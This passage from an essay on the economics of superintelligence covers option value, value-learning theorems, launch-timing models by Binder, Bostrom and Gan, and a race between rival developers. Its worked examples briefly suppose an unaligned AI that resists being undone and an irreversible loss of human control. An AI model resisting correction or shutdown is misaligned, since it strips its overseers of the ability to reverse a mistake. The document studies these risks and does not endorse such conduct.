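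Another of Epstein's examples is a firm that must choose its stock of machinery before it knows the price of its product, but can hire workers afterwards. The prospect of learning makes it buy less machinery in some cases and more in others, which Epstein took as evidence against the effect. Narain and colleagues answer that the more flexible choice depends on how easily workers can replace machines. If they can do so easily, a small stock lets the firm produce a wider range of output. If they cannot, a large stock does. In both cases the prospect of learning moves the firm towards the more flexible choice. They measure flexibility by what the firm can still produce, and this seems the right measure for AI as well. A society with few powerful machines does not necessarily have more possible futures open to it than a society with many.

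AI capability also comes in degrees, and a partial step can be a way to learn. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari 2026) models a company that can adopt AI fully now, wait, or run a pilot. Tewari is an investor writing about business software, so his results bear on superintelligence only by analogy. In his model, a pilot is better than waiting exactly when the capability it builds is expected to be worth more than the pilot costs. The company can also abandon a pilot and lose only what it spent. A superintelligence project's losses might not be limited in this way, because a system built to find out whether stronger ones are dangerous could be dangerous itself.

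### When waiting is irreversible too

In the land example, waiting takes a little time and leaves every other option unchanged. Economists found early on that climate policy is different. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, analysed two opposite mistakes. A society may emit too much and cause environmental harm that it cannot reverse, or it may spend heavily on pollution control, find that the harm would have been small, and be unable to get its money back. The prospect of learning more favours emitting less because of the first risk and investing less in pollution control because of the second, so the two effects work in opposite directions.

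Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13–18% of all the carbon dioxide people emit will stay in the atmosphere for several thousand years. In their model, this lasting stock of gases affects the best policy more than the sunk cost of control equipment does, though they say this is somewhat at odds with earlier findings. The theory shows that both effects exist, but which is larger depends on the facts and on how a modeller describes them.

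The debate about superintelligence has the same structure. People who build too early may be unable to go back, while people who wait lose those who die in the meantime and may lose the ability to build at all. Arrow and Fisher's theorem does not show whether building or waiting is better when both close off options. Because waiting is only partly reversible, its supporters cannot call it the cautious choice on the grounds of reversibility.

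Narain and Fisher's model also weakens a common argument for delay. In the model, a climate catastrophe reduces everyone's welfare to zero forever, and people find out only when it happens. They cannot act on the news, so waiting for it has no option value. If emissions make the catastrophe more likely, people still have reason to emit less, but only to avoid the danger. The same holds for superintelligence if the first clear evidence that it was a mistake would be the disaster itself. Quasi-option value requires a warning that arrives while people can still choose. Theory, experiments on weaker systems and a better understanding of what people want could all provide such a warning.

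Even a simple irreversible investment can be worth making early. Viscusi (1988), in *Irreversible environmental investments with uncertain benefit levels*, found that irreversibility need not favour smaller first steps, as it usually does, if costs change over time, for instance because adding to a project later carries a fixed charge. He also found that rising benefits favour a larger step. An optimist about AI could argue from these findings that going slowly at first may be a mistake if cures and wealth from AI become more valuable as the population ages, or if restarting a halted industry is expensive.

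### A theorem about refining one's values

The economists' planner knows what she wants but is unsure about the world, whereas the long reflection is also supposed to teach people what they want. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) extends the mathematics to this case. It starts from I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free evidence cannot lower a rational person's expected utility, provided, among other things, that her choice does not change how likely the possible states of the world are. The paper proves a counterpart for refining one's values.

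Refining means dividing an option into finer ones that the person had not distinguished. In their example, an arborist and a baker both claim a rare orange. At first, each sees only two options, sharing the fruit or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that the arborist wants the seeds and the baker wants the rind, so one way of sharing gives both nearly everything they care about.

The theorem for one person has these conditions:

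- Her current valuation of an option equals what she expects it to be after reflection. She may expect to change her mind, but not in a direction she can already predict.
- She thinks it possible that the finer options will differ in value.
- Each finer option has some probability, so neither is already ruled out.
- Reflection is free.

If these hold when she refines the option she currently likes best, reflecting before she chooses gives her strictly higher expected utility. The proof is short. Before reflecting, she values the option at the average of its finer versions. Afterwards she can pick the better version, and the larger of two unequal numbers is greater than any average that gives weight to both.

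Suppose superintelligence could be built in two versions, one in which many countries share control and one in which a single company holds it. People think the two are equally likely to come about. They expect reflection to show that one is worth 70 and the other 10, but they don't yet know which. Before reflecting, they therefore value building superintelligence at the average, 40. After reflecting, they choose the version worth 70 and gain 30. This gain requires only that people can pick the better version once they know which it is, not that they are wise.

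London and Mohseni also allow for costs. If each round of reflection costs the same and the gains shrink steadily towards zero, people should continue as long as the next round is expected to gain at least what it costs, so reflection always ends. If successive rounds gain 16, 8, 4 and 2 and each costs 3, they should reflect three times, for a net gain of 19. If each round costs 20, they should not reflect at all.

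### Whether a society meets the conditions

The first condition is hard for a society to meet over a long period. Someone who expects people to reject superintelligence out of habit after a thousand years without it can predict the direction of the change, so she will not regard their later valuation as a better version of her own. The condition also rules out one argument for waiting. Supporters of delay who already expect reflection to show that superintelligence is a bad idea should lower their valuation of it now, and can't count the expected change as a benefit of reflecting.

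London and Mohseni set aside experiences that transform what a person wants, and model only changes that come from spelling out more exactly what someone is already committed to. A government that spends three years studying who should control advanced AI is doing something close to this. After many centuries of reflection, the people reaching conclusions would be different people with a different upbringing, and some of their conclusions would replace today's values. Ord might answer that moral progress has always happened this way, and he may be right, but the theorem does not cover such changes.

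Most people probably think that different ways of building superintelligence could differ in value, so a society easily meets the second and third conditions. But people die and other dangers continue while a society reflects. The version with a cost covers these losses only if the cost of each round stays the same. London and Mohseni leave uncertain costs to future work, and the main cost of waiting, a catastrophe before people decide, is uncertain.

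The proof also assumes that she can choose between the options once she can tell them apart. In the example, people who learn that shared control is worth 70 and a single company's control only 10 gain nothing if they cannot stop the company. They still face an even chance of each outcome, so the expected value is again 40.

Society is made up of many agents, and London and Mohseni also offer results for two. In a simple game where one player's gain is the other's loss, they prove that if either player refines an option, the best equilibrium for the two together improves on average. In a bargain over dividing something, both sides expect to gain if they may turn out to care about different parts of it, and in the extreme case each side's payoff doubles. Like MacAskill's hope for moral trade, these results are encouraging for groups with different values. But the players must share beliefs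 about how refinement may turn out, and the game result fails if they are sure that their interests will remain perfectly opposed. It also concerns only the best equilibrium, which rivals do not always reach. The bargaining result assumes that what each side would get without a deal stays the same while they think, which would not hold if one country could build in secret during a pause.

Together, the conditions fit a pause of a few years, in which people who share most of their commitments study a choice they still control. They fit a reflection of thousands of years, which Ord would ideally like, much less well.

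### A worked example

The theorems show what matters but not how much. An illustrative example can put the pieces together, though its numbers are invented and are not estimates of anything. Suppose that building superintelligence is worth +100 with probability 0.8 and −200 otherwise, and never building is worth 0. Building now has an expected value of

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40.

Suppose that waiting costs 10% of whatever people would later get. If they learn nothing, they build anyway and get 36. If they learn the truth, they build only when it is good and get 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 72. The quasi-option value, after the cost of waiting, is 36. If waiting reveals the truth with chance a, and otherwise teaches them nothing, it is worth

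72a + 36(1 − a) = 36 + 36a.

This exceeds 40 once a is greater than 1/9, so even a 12% chance of learning the truth justifies the wait. Such a small chance is enough because the loss from a bad outcome is so large. If the bad outcome were −50, building now would be worth 70 and waiting would win only if a were above about 0.78. The threshold also depends on the starting probability that building goes well. Someone who gives building a 95% chance of going well, with −200 otherwise, needs a to be above about 0.94. Someone who gives it 60% should not build now at all, and gains from waiting if there is any chance of learning.

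Waiting may also bring losses. If people are certain to learn the truth, but there is a chance p of a disaster worth −200 before they do, waiting is worth 72(1 − p) − 200p. This is more than 40 if p is below about 12%. If the only risk is instead that people lose the power to build, which leaves them with 0, waiting is still better if the chance of that is below about 44%. If a is 0.5, these limits fall to about 5.5% and 26%. A disaster lowers the value of waiting far more than a lost opportunity does, and the two risks can add up. If people are certain to learn the truth and the chance of disaster is 5%, waiting is better only if the chance of losing the power to build is below about 26%.

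At Ord's estimate of one in thirty per century for an engineered pandemic, the risk of disaster would reach 12% after about 370 years. The loss from waiting would be much more than 10% by then, so the true limit would come sooner.

The aligned-AI-first order means building now and then finding out. Assume, generously, that the AI always discovers the truth, and that if building was a mistake, people can undo it with chance k and return to 0. They might fail because know-how has spread, or succeed because the AI obeys an order to stop. The order is worth

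0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × (1 − k) × 200 = 40 + 40k.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Never build | 0 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 36 |
| Build now, with no chance of undoing it | 40 |
| Wait with tools, a = 0.5 | 54 |
| Build aligned AI first, k = 0.5 | 60 |
| Wait with tools, a = 1 | 72 |
| Build aligned AI first, k = 1 | 80 |

Building aligned AI first is better than learning with tools first if k is greater than 0.9a − 0.1. That threshold is 0.8 with full learning (a = 1) and 0.35 with half learning (a = 0.5). If a and k were equal, building aligned AI first would always be better, because it avoids the loss from waiting. Learning with tools first is therefore better only if people are clearly better at finding the truth with tools than they would be at undoing a mistake with AI's help. A risk of disaster during the wait lowers the threshold for k. With full learning and a 5%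 chance of disaster, waiting is worth about 58, and k needs to exceed only 0.46.

Most of the disagreement between the two camps is about the values of a and k. Someone who thinks that human philosophy has made little progress will assign a low value to a, and someone who thinks that no government would ever give up a working superintelligence will assign a low value to k. A person who believes both will find the two orders nearly equal, since 40 + 40k and 36 + 36a are then both near 40. The risks of each order will then matter more to that person than what people could learn.

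### What the example leaves out

The chance of undoing a mistake, k, must be conditional on building having been a mistake. In some of those cases the AI was never aligned and resists, so nobody can undo the mistake. Suppose half the bad cases are like this and people could undo 90% of the others. Then k is 0.45, and the aligned-AI-first order is worth 58, which is less than full learning with tools but still more than half learning. The assumption that AI always finds the truth is also generous. If it does so only with chance b, the value falls to 40 + 40bk. With b and k both 0.8, that is about 66.

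The example assumes that whatever people learn is true, but reflection might mislead them. Suppose it always gives a verdict, which is right with probability c whether building is good or bad. People who wait and follow the verdict get 108c − 36, which beats building now only if c is above about 0.70. At 0.6 they get about 29, less than if they had waited and learned nothing. People who knew how unreliable the verdict was would ignore it and build, getting 36. Dai's worry about collective overconfidence applies here, because a society that trusted its own conclusions too much would do worse by reflecting and then acting on the answer. Good's theorem does not rule this out, since it assumes people give evidence the weight it deserves.

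The example gives never building a value of 0 with no uncertainty, though a world without superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly. It includes no intermediate step, such as stopping at AI of roughly human ability. The loss from waiting is a fixed 10%, whether people wait five years or five hundred. The example also has only one decision-maker, so no rival can build superintelligence during the wait.

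It also puts every outcome on one scale. People who disagree about how much future generations count would replace the 10% and the −200 with very different numbers, so they could agree on the arithmetic and still reach opposite decisions.

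## Models of when a single decision-maker should build

The worked example counted a 10% loss to people from waiting, whether they waited five years or five hundred. Timing models count a loss for each year of waiting, so they can give a date for building. The models below assume a single decision-maker who controls the pace of development and has no rivals. Their dates range from today to several centuries from now, mainly because the models differ in whose interests they include.

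### What delay costs on a cosmic scale

*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, has about 10^13 stars. If each could support ten billion people, humanity would lose more than 10^13 potential lives for every second of delay. If people could live as computer simulations, the loss would be about 10^29 per second.

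Bostrom concluded from these numbers that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of ten million years loses only about 1% of a billion-year future. A one-point increase in the chance of losing that whole future is an equally large expected loss, so he would accept a delay that long to cut the risk of extinction by one percentage point. The argument assumes that value adds up across people and does not shrink with distance in time, though he thinks it still holds if both assumptions are moderately weakened.

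He also considered a person-affecting view, on which people's obligations are mainly to those who exist now or will come to exist. If nobody alive today will live to see the galaxies settled, each of them would lose about 40 years of life in a sudden extinction. Extinction is then a very important problem, but it doesn't outweigh all others. If people now alive have even a 1% chance of surviving that long, they might gain an astronomical amount, but only if new technology arrives before they die. Someone with this view has to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The 2003 paper already contains the outline of Bostrom's 2026 argument for moving quickly.

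Bostrom's 2003 paper is about technology in general, so it does not address whether humanity should ever build superintelligence. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe. A permanent ban on superintelligence would qualify if people could not settle space without superintelligence, but not if enhanced humans could do so with other technology. The argument does not include the possibility of learning which is true.

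### Binder's condition

In 2021 Damon Binder published a small model, which Bostrom cites as a forerunner of his own, that turns the comparison between delay and risk into a launch date. Each year there is a chance d that some other catastrophe ends humanity. If people launch superintelligence, there is a chance p that the launch itself does so. Safety research lowers p by a proportion g each year. A successful launch ends all danger. If people launch at time t, their chance of success is

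e^(−dt) × (1 − p(t)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch and the second is the chance of surviving the launch itself. Waiting another year costs d(1 − p), because a catastrophe may come first, and gains gp, because the launch becomes safer. People should wait while gp is larger than d(1 − p). The two are equal, and the best moment has come, when

p = d / (g + d).

Suppose step risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year. If state risk is 0.1% a year, people should launch when step risk reaches about 2%, which takes about 46 years. Their overall chance of success is then about 94%, compared with 80% if they launch at once. If state risk is instead 2.5% a year, they should launch once step risk is 33% or lower. It starts at 20%, so they should launch at once.

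*How do AI timelines affect existential risk* argues for a simpler rule, that delay tends to lower total existential risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all other risks, and to raise it otherwise. Unlike Binder's condition, this rule leaves out the speed of progress. If step risk is 90% but research never lowers it, each year of waiting only adds danger. The same page mentions that cognitive enhancement could lower AI risk. In Binder's terms, people like Yudkowsky and Soares, who would use the delay to make researchers more intelligent, are hoping to raise g.

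Estimates of d and p are guesses. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, modelled a similar trade-off for the years 2015 to 2100, using estimates from participants at a conference of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19%, including 5 points from advanced AI. If the other 14 points were spread evenly over 85 years, state risk would be about 0.18% a year. With step risk starting at 5% and falling by a twentieth of its value each year, Binder's condition implies waiting about eight years. If the participants had put the other risks at 28 points instead of 14, it would imply not waiting at all.

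In the model, never building can be the best choice only if state risk can fall to zero. With any constant yearly chance of extinction, humanity eventually dies out without superintelligence. Never building has a value of zero by assumption, which no amount of reflection could change, so even a launch with a 99% chance of killing everyone is better. If people could remove state risk without superintelligence, as Ord hopes in his idea of existential security, the acceptable step risk would also be zero. Every successful launch has the same value in the model, so a superintelligence that obeyed a dictator would count as a success.

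If step risk falls exponentially, Binder's condition implies a much shorter wait than Bostrom's ten million years, which is the longest delay that one percentage point of safety is worth. If there were no state risk, delay lost only a billionth of the future each year, and step risk started at 20% and fell by 5% a year, the best wait would be about 320 years. By then the risk would be about two in 100 million, and further waiting would gain almost nothing. Ord's thousands of years fit the model only if progress is very slow. If step risk fell by 0.5% a year, the best wait would be about 2,800 years.

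### The 97% threshold

Bostrom's 2026 paper does the calculation for people now alive. It begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without superintelligence, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and the median age, a little over 30. With superintelligence, medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching gives more expected years of life when

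(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is below about 97%.

This result depends almost entirely on the ratio of 1,400 to 40. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40 that people could otherwise expect, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom considers 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out progress against accidents and the possibility of copying minds into computers. But a higher figure would barely raise the threshold, which is already about 97%, and the threshold could fall a long way if he is wrong about ageing.

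The threshold also depends on the assumption that a failed launch does nothing worse than kill people. Bostrom gives positive weights to life before and after the launch, so the calculation excludes outcomes in which people survive in servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as life after a successful launch would be good, the threshold would fall to about 49%.

### How long to wait

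Bostrom then allows people to wait while safety improves. He derives the best launch time from three rates. Before launch, the yearly death rate m0 is 2.5%, or one in 40. After a successful launch, m1 is about 0.07%. Step risk falls continuously at a rate r. The best moment to launch is when step risk reaches

(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

This is Binder's condition with an individual's death rate in place of humanity's yearly risk of extinction, and with a small correction because people still die occasionally after the launch. The formula gives these waits, in years:

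| Yearly fall in step risk | Step risk at which to launch | Wait if risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | none | 14 | 31 |
| 5% | 32% | none | none | 9 | 18 | 21 |
| 20% | 10% | none | 3 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.6 | 4.8 |

The wait is longest when the starting risk is high and progress is fairly slow. A long wait is unnecessary if progress is very fast, and pointless if progress is very slow unless the starting risk is extremely high. In the 50% column, for example, the wait rises from zero to nine years and then falls to about four as research speeds up.

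The best wait can be short and still leave a very high risk. If the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone starts at 50% and falls by 5% of its current value each year, the best wait is about nine years, which leaves a 32% chance that everyone dies. Life expectancy with that wait is about 774 years, compared with 700 for an immediate launch.

In the model, repeating the calculation each year does not postpone the launch forever, because the best time to launch depends on the level of risk, which is lower each time. An online critic objected that it would, since the average person alive would always have about 40 years left. An endless delay, like that of Bostrom's swimmer, requires impatience that changes with time or decision-makers who keep changing.

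### Impatience, better lives and caution

Some people value a year of life less the further away it is. If they discount each future year by 3%, which Bostrom calls a medium rate, the centuries after a successful launch lose most of their value. In the example with a starting risk of 50% and progress of 5% a year, the best wait lengthens from nine years to about 15, and the go/no-go threshold falls from 97% to about 44%. At a 50% risk, people with this discount rate should therefore prefer never launching to launching now, although they would still prefer a later launch to either.

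A better life after launch shortens the best wait. If a year then is worth twice as much as a year now, the best wait in the same example, with the 3% discount, is about six years. Making life a thousand times better instead of twice as good changes the result less than one might expect, because people who care almost entirely about reaching the new world only have to compare the risk of dying before the launch with the risk of dying in it. In the example, they should never launch at a step risk above about 52%, however good the new life would be. When the gain in quality is large, discounting can shorten the best wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

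Most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or immediately killed them. Bostrom represents this caution by assuming that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before, with a curvature of 0.26, which he describes as typical of health economics. In the simple choice between building now and never building, this lowers the highest acceptable risk only from 97% to about 93%. A curvature of 0.8 would lower it to about 51%. The conclusion that very high risks are worth taking therefore depends heavily on how people value a very long life, which nobody has experienced.

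In a related 2024 model by the economist Charles Jones, as Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The best length of time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer. If AI also lowers death rates, the planner should accept much more risk.

### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

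The models so far assume that AGI is ready to launch and that safety improves at a constant rate. Bostrom's later models divide the time before launch into the period until AGI becomes technically possible and a deliberate pause after that. He expects risk to fall fastest early in the pause, because being able to study the real system gives researchers a "safety windfall". He tries eight scenarios, with AGI available now or in 5, 10 or 20 years and with different rates of progress. In many of them the best pause lasts months or a few years.

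Suppose launching superintelligence carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, and each year of waiting lowers people's chance of benefiting from it by about 2 percentage points because some die first. Before AGI exists, safety research lowers the risk by only 1 point a year, so waiting does more harm than good. In the first year after AGI arrives, research halves the risk to 10%, a gain of 10 points that far exceeds the 2 lost by waiting. In the second year the risk falls only to 9.5%, which is too little to justify the delay. In this example, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly, pause for a year and then launch. The paper summarizes this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

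If people could also choose how long the first phase lasts, they should shorten it in many of Bostrom's scenarios. In others, they should shorten it to reach the period of fast safety progress sooner, and still pause.

The argument for hurrying to AGI and then pausing depends on safety research advancing quickly once there is an AGI to study. If most safety progress came from theory, or from studying weaker systems, there would be less reason to hurry. The argument also assumes that the decision-maker can pause after reaching AGI. Bostrom notes that the leading developer is currently only a few months ahead, if anyone is clearly ahead at all, so a developer that paused alone for a year would lose its lead.

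Background death rates also affect how long the best pause is, but less than one might expect. If near-AGI systems lowered death rates to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would be longer, but not dramatically longer, at least with a 3% discount rate. With a lower discount rate, it would sometimes be much longer. If AI instead made the world more dangerous and doubled the death rate to 5% a year, the best pause would be somewhat shorter.

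### Learning whether a system is safe

In Bostrom's most elaborate model, people learn about the risk of launching AGI by testing the system. They initially consider it equally likely that the risk is 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99% when AGI first becomes available. Each time safety work cuts the risk by another 20%, they run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. They then decide whether to launch or keep working on safety.

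Before any test, the average estimate of the risk is 50%. If safety work did not change the risk, one pass would lower the estimate to about 20% and one failure would raise it to about 80%. It therefore makes sense to launch early after good results and wait longer after a run of failures. A plan that responds to evidence does better than any fixed launch date, but the gains in Bostrom's results are small in percentage terms. He attributes this partly to his assumption that tests are infrequent and insensitive.

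This is a kind of quasi-option value, but people learn only whether the system is safe enough yet, and no test can show that even a safe superintelligence would be a mistake. In the simplest model, never launching would be justified if the risk stayed above about 97% with no prospect of improvement, but Bostrom describes this as a corner case. He writes that even if people stopped dying altogether, launching could still be best eventually, provided that life afterwards would be much better, people were somewhat impatient and safety kept improving.

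### How a pause can go wrong

The models assume that the decision-maker perfectly controls when superintelligence is built, but Bostrom warns that nobody has this control. He lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm besides delaying the benefits. For example, warnings about AI could be discredited, development could move to secret or military projects, and a ban described as temporary could become permanent. All three bear on whether waiting keeps options open.

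Other items concern politics and economics. Poorly designed rules might produce "safety theater", with developers filling in forms instead of reducing risk. Countries that agreed to a pause might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. A pause might cause a recession and make people see the world as a struggle over limited resources. Some campaigners might become violent, and attitudes to AI might become too polarised for sensible legislation. AI companies and their supporters might unite against safety researchers and cut their funding and influence. Like Barnett, he fears that AI might advance suddenly once a pause ended, and adds that the world would have had no chance to adapt to weaker systems.

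He does not estimate how likely any of these is, and the calculations of the best date leave them out. He also mentions benefits of a failed campaign, such as more money for safety research. The list is useful for designing a pause that avoids these problems, but it cannot show that attempting a pause does more harm than good. A similar list for his own strategy might include developers hurrying to AGI and then finding that they cannot stop.

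The harms of a pause depend on who pauses. If the leading developer uses part of its lead for extra precautions, the pause ends when a competitor catches up, so it needs no new authority and can hardly become permanent. It is also very short if the race is close. A government moratorium can last longer but brings more of the listed dangers. An international ban with effective inspection avoids some of those risks but is the most likely to become permanent, since no country could continue the work. Bostrom suggests a more limited agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the largest data centres are idle.

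He lists a permanent ban as a failure because it would prevent "the immense promise of superintelligence" from being realised. This follows from his models, in which never building is almost always worse than building at some point. Someone who thought humanity might reasonably decide against superintelligence would call some permanent bans a success, and would want the pause to include a way of making that decision.

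### Whose lives count

Binder's condition and Bostrom's formula differ mainly in whose loss they measure. Suppose step risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Replacing only the yearly loss from waiting gives very different answers:

| Whose interests count | Yearly loss from waiting | Step risk at which to launch | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with 10 years left | 10% | 66% | none |
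| The average person alive, with 40 years left | 2.5% | 32% | 9 years |
| A person with 60 years left | 1.7% | 23% | 15 years |
| Humanity, with 0.1% state risk a year | 0.1% | 2% | 64 years |
| Humanity, with no state risk and a billionth of its future lost each year | one in a billion | 2 in 100 million | about 330 years |

The first three rows show a conflict among people now alive. Bostrom points out that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time or less to lose. If society gives extra weight to people who are worse off, the best date is earlier. He rejects the opposing view that a person has had a full life by about 70 and gains little from more years, which would give more weight to the young, who can wait longer. He argues that extra years at 80 are unattractive mainly because of problems such as illness and loneliness, which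 he expects superintelligence to remove.

The last two rows show how much difference it makes to count the interests of later generations. Launching at the best time for the average person now alive would carry about a one-in-three risk of losing the whole human future, which would be reckless by the standards of his 2003 paper. The fourth row gives a rough version of the impersonal calculation that his 2026 paper leaves out.

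People can also compromise between the rows. Suppose people now alive would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of everyone who might come later. In the same example, their expected remaining life would fall from about 774 years to 696, but they could wait almost 22 years instead of nine and launch at a risk of 16% instead of 32%. A modest concern for future generations halves the risk here because, near the date that is best for people now alive, waiting a few more years reduces each person's life expectancy very little.

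Counting future generations lengthens the wait but does not by itself favour never building. A constant state risk threatens them too, and in Binder's model they need superintelligence to escape it. Their interests favour never building only if humanity could survive and do well without superintelligence, or if building it might lead to something worse than extinction. Counting them also makes a wrong choice much worse, because a mistaken launch takes 40 years of life from the average person alive but could deprive everyone who would have lived later of their whole lives.

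### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's argument for acceleration abhorrent, though he names Bostrom among the people who have most influenced his views on AI. He objects first that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Bostrom says so openly, but Häggström sees the statement as a way for Bostrom to disown the conclusions if anyone challenges them. Häggström compares the paper to a motte-and-bailey, in which someone argues for a bold claim and retreats to a modest one under attack, and he thinks researchers are responsible for which question they publish on first.

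Bostrom writes that the analysis does not on its own support any particular policy, and he has told critics online that he would not endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He sees it as one element that a more complex moral view might include. But the paper ends with practical advice, the harbour slogan, and a busy reader could easily miss that this advice leaves out all future generations. The paper's fault is more in its presentation than in its calculation, since philosophers often work out what a single moral view implies.

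Häggström's second objection is that Bostrom measures well-being instead of what people want. People want their grandchildren to live, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom discusses concern only for people who are alive now, and argues that old people's concern for the young roughly cancels young people's concern for the old. This does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, which always favours caution. Häggström also doubts that ordinary people would accept a 95%, 20% or even 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey, so this is a guess, though probably a good one for the 95% figure.

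His third objection is that a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone builds superintelligence, and he notes that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. The objection is strong, because a patient who chooses risky surgery takes the risk for himself, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would impose the risk on everyone. Bostrom could answer that a long delay also affects people who haven't consented to it, including those who will die while they wait, but that is a reason to ask people about both launching and waiting. People would also need time to understand the choice before they could give informed consent, and the tools-first order is partly meant to provide that time.

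Another critic points out that, in Bostrom's model, a 97% chance that everyone dies has the same value as certainly killing 97% of people so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, though it is arguably better, since the survivors could rebuild and have descendants. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not that the risk is acceptable. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat deliberate killing differently from letting technology advance. Even so, the comparison shows that an average is a poor guide to whether a risk is fair.

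### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

A regulator might want to promise both that AI development will stay below some level of danger and that it will not fall far behind schedule. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan asks when one rule can meet both goals. In the model, a company divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI more capable and researching safety. A risk ceiling limits the danger each month of an irreversible loss of human control, and a deadline limits how late any stage of development may arrive.

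The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, going from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A 12-month delay is possible before the deadline, which makes 30 months in all. Without any new safety knowledge, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve the danger almost six times. If the company devoted all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months at the assumed productivity, and the whole reduction would take about 17 months.

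This leaves some room only if safety research is productive enough. If it were less than 0.57 times as productive as the model assumes, the halvings would take more than 30 months, and no rule could satisfy both promises. A feasible plan needs productivity somewhat above this minimum.

Gan then describes a plan that keeps both promises if research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. The company does only safety research for 12 months, then follows its original development path a year late. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so development takes one eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. If research is 0.69 times as productive as assumed, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers receive nothing for the first 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. If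 the regulator could be sure that research was as productive as assumed, a different version of the plan would reduce that loss to 4.1%, also with an 8% risk.

Productivity here means how much each month of research reduces danger, and nobody has measured it. Gan sets it so that a 12-month pause cuts the risk from 75% to 40%, based on his reading of another AI Futures Project judgement. He calls the numbers judgements, not estimates. The low risk depends more on these numbers than on the ceiling. A company could stay below the monthly ceiling for all 30 months and still face up to a 77% chance of catastrophe. If safety research achieved nothing, some ways of slowing down would raise the risk. For example, requiring the company to spend fixed shares of computing power on customers and safety would add 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with dangerous systems.

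Gan's results also qualify Bostrom's preference for a late pause. With constant productivity, the best time for a 12-month pause is at the start, and a pause then cuts the risk by 60 points. The start remains the best time even if safety research becomes three times as productive during development. The best time moves to month nine only if productivity triples and half of what researchers learn early becomes useless for later systems. Even then, waiting improves the result by only about three points.

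His model assumes that the company obeys, that somebody can measure the danger, and that inspectors can tell safety research from research that makes AI more capable, which is hard in practice. It represents rivals only through the fixed deadline. It also assumes that development always finishes and that the danger ends at that point, so people cannot decide to stop for good. The regulator commits to a rule before learning how productive safety research is. The model can be used to find safer ways to build, but nobody in it can learn that building is a mistake.

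### Adding "never" to a timing model

A small change to Binder's model shows how the possibility of learning that superintelligence should never be built would affect the launch date. Suppose there is a 10% chance that superintelligence would be a mistake even if the launch went well, and that avoiding it would then be worth as much as a successful launch is worth otherwise. This assumes that humanity could do well without superintelligence, which Binder's original model rules out. Suppose also that if superintelligence would be a mistake, people have a 1% chance of discovering this each year. These numbers are invented.

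If step risk starts at 20% and falls by 5% a year, and state risk is 0.1% a year, the chance of discovering that superintelligence would be a mistake raises the best wait from 46 years to about 64. At 46 years, the benefit and harm of waiting slightly longer are equal, so any further reason to wait moves the date later. If superintelligence would be a mistake, people have only about a 47% chance of finding out within 64 years, and otherwise they build it.

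For people now alive, this kind of learning is worth much less. With a yearly death rate of 2.5% and the same step risk, another year of waiting loses about 0.9 percentage points of the chance of success. If building would be a mistake that left them no better off than dead, learning this would save the average person 40 of the 1,400 years at stake. Even if one year of reflection were certain to reveal the truth, it would gain only about 0.3 points, so it would be worth the delay only if the mistake could be worse than death. If a bad outcome were as bad as a good one is good, the same year of reflection would gain about 10 points.

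## Models of rivals who can each build

The timing models assume a single decision-maker who can wait for as long as waiting seems useful. In practice, several companies and at least two governments might build advanced AI, and the first to do so ends the wait for everyone. If three developers each have an independent 90% chance of holding back until people have decided, the chance that all three do is about 73%. With ten developers, it is about 35%.

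In the earlier example, building now was worth 40, and waiting until people had learned the truth was worth 72. Suppose that a rival builds first with probability q. If the rival is as likely as anyone else to build well, waiting is worth 72(1 − q) + 40q, which is never less than 40. Waiting then does the world no harm, though whoever waited may lose influence. If the rival has only a 60% chance of building well instead of 80%, its building is worth −20, and waiting beats building now only if q is below about 35%. So people have two reasons to hurry, distrust of the rival's competence and a desire to win.

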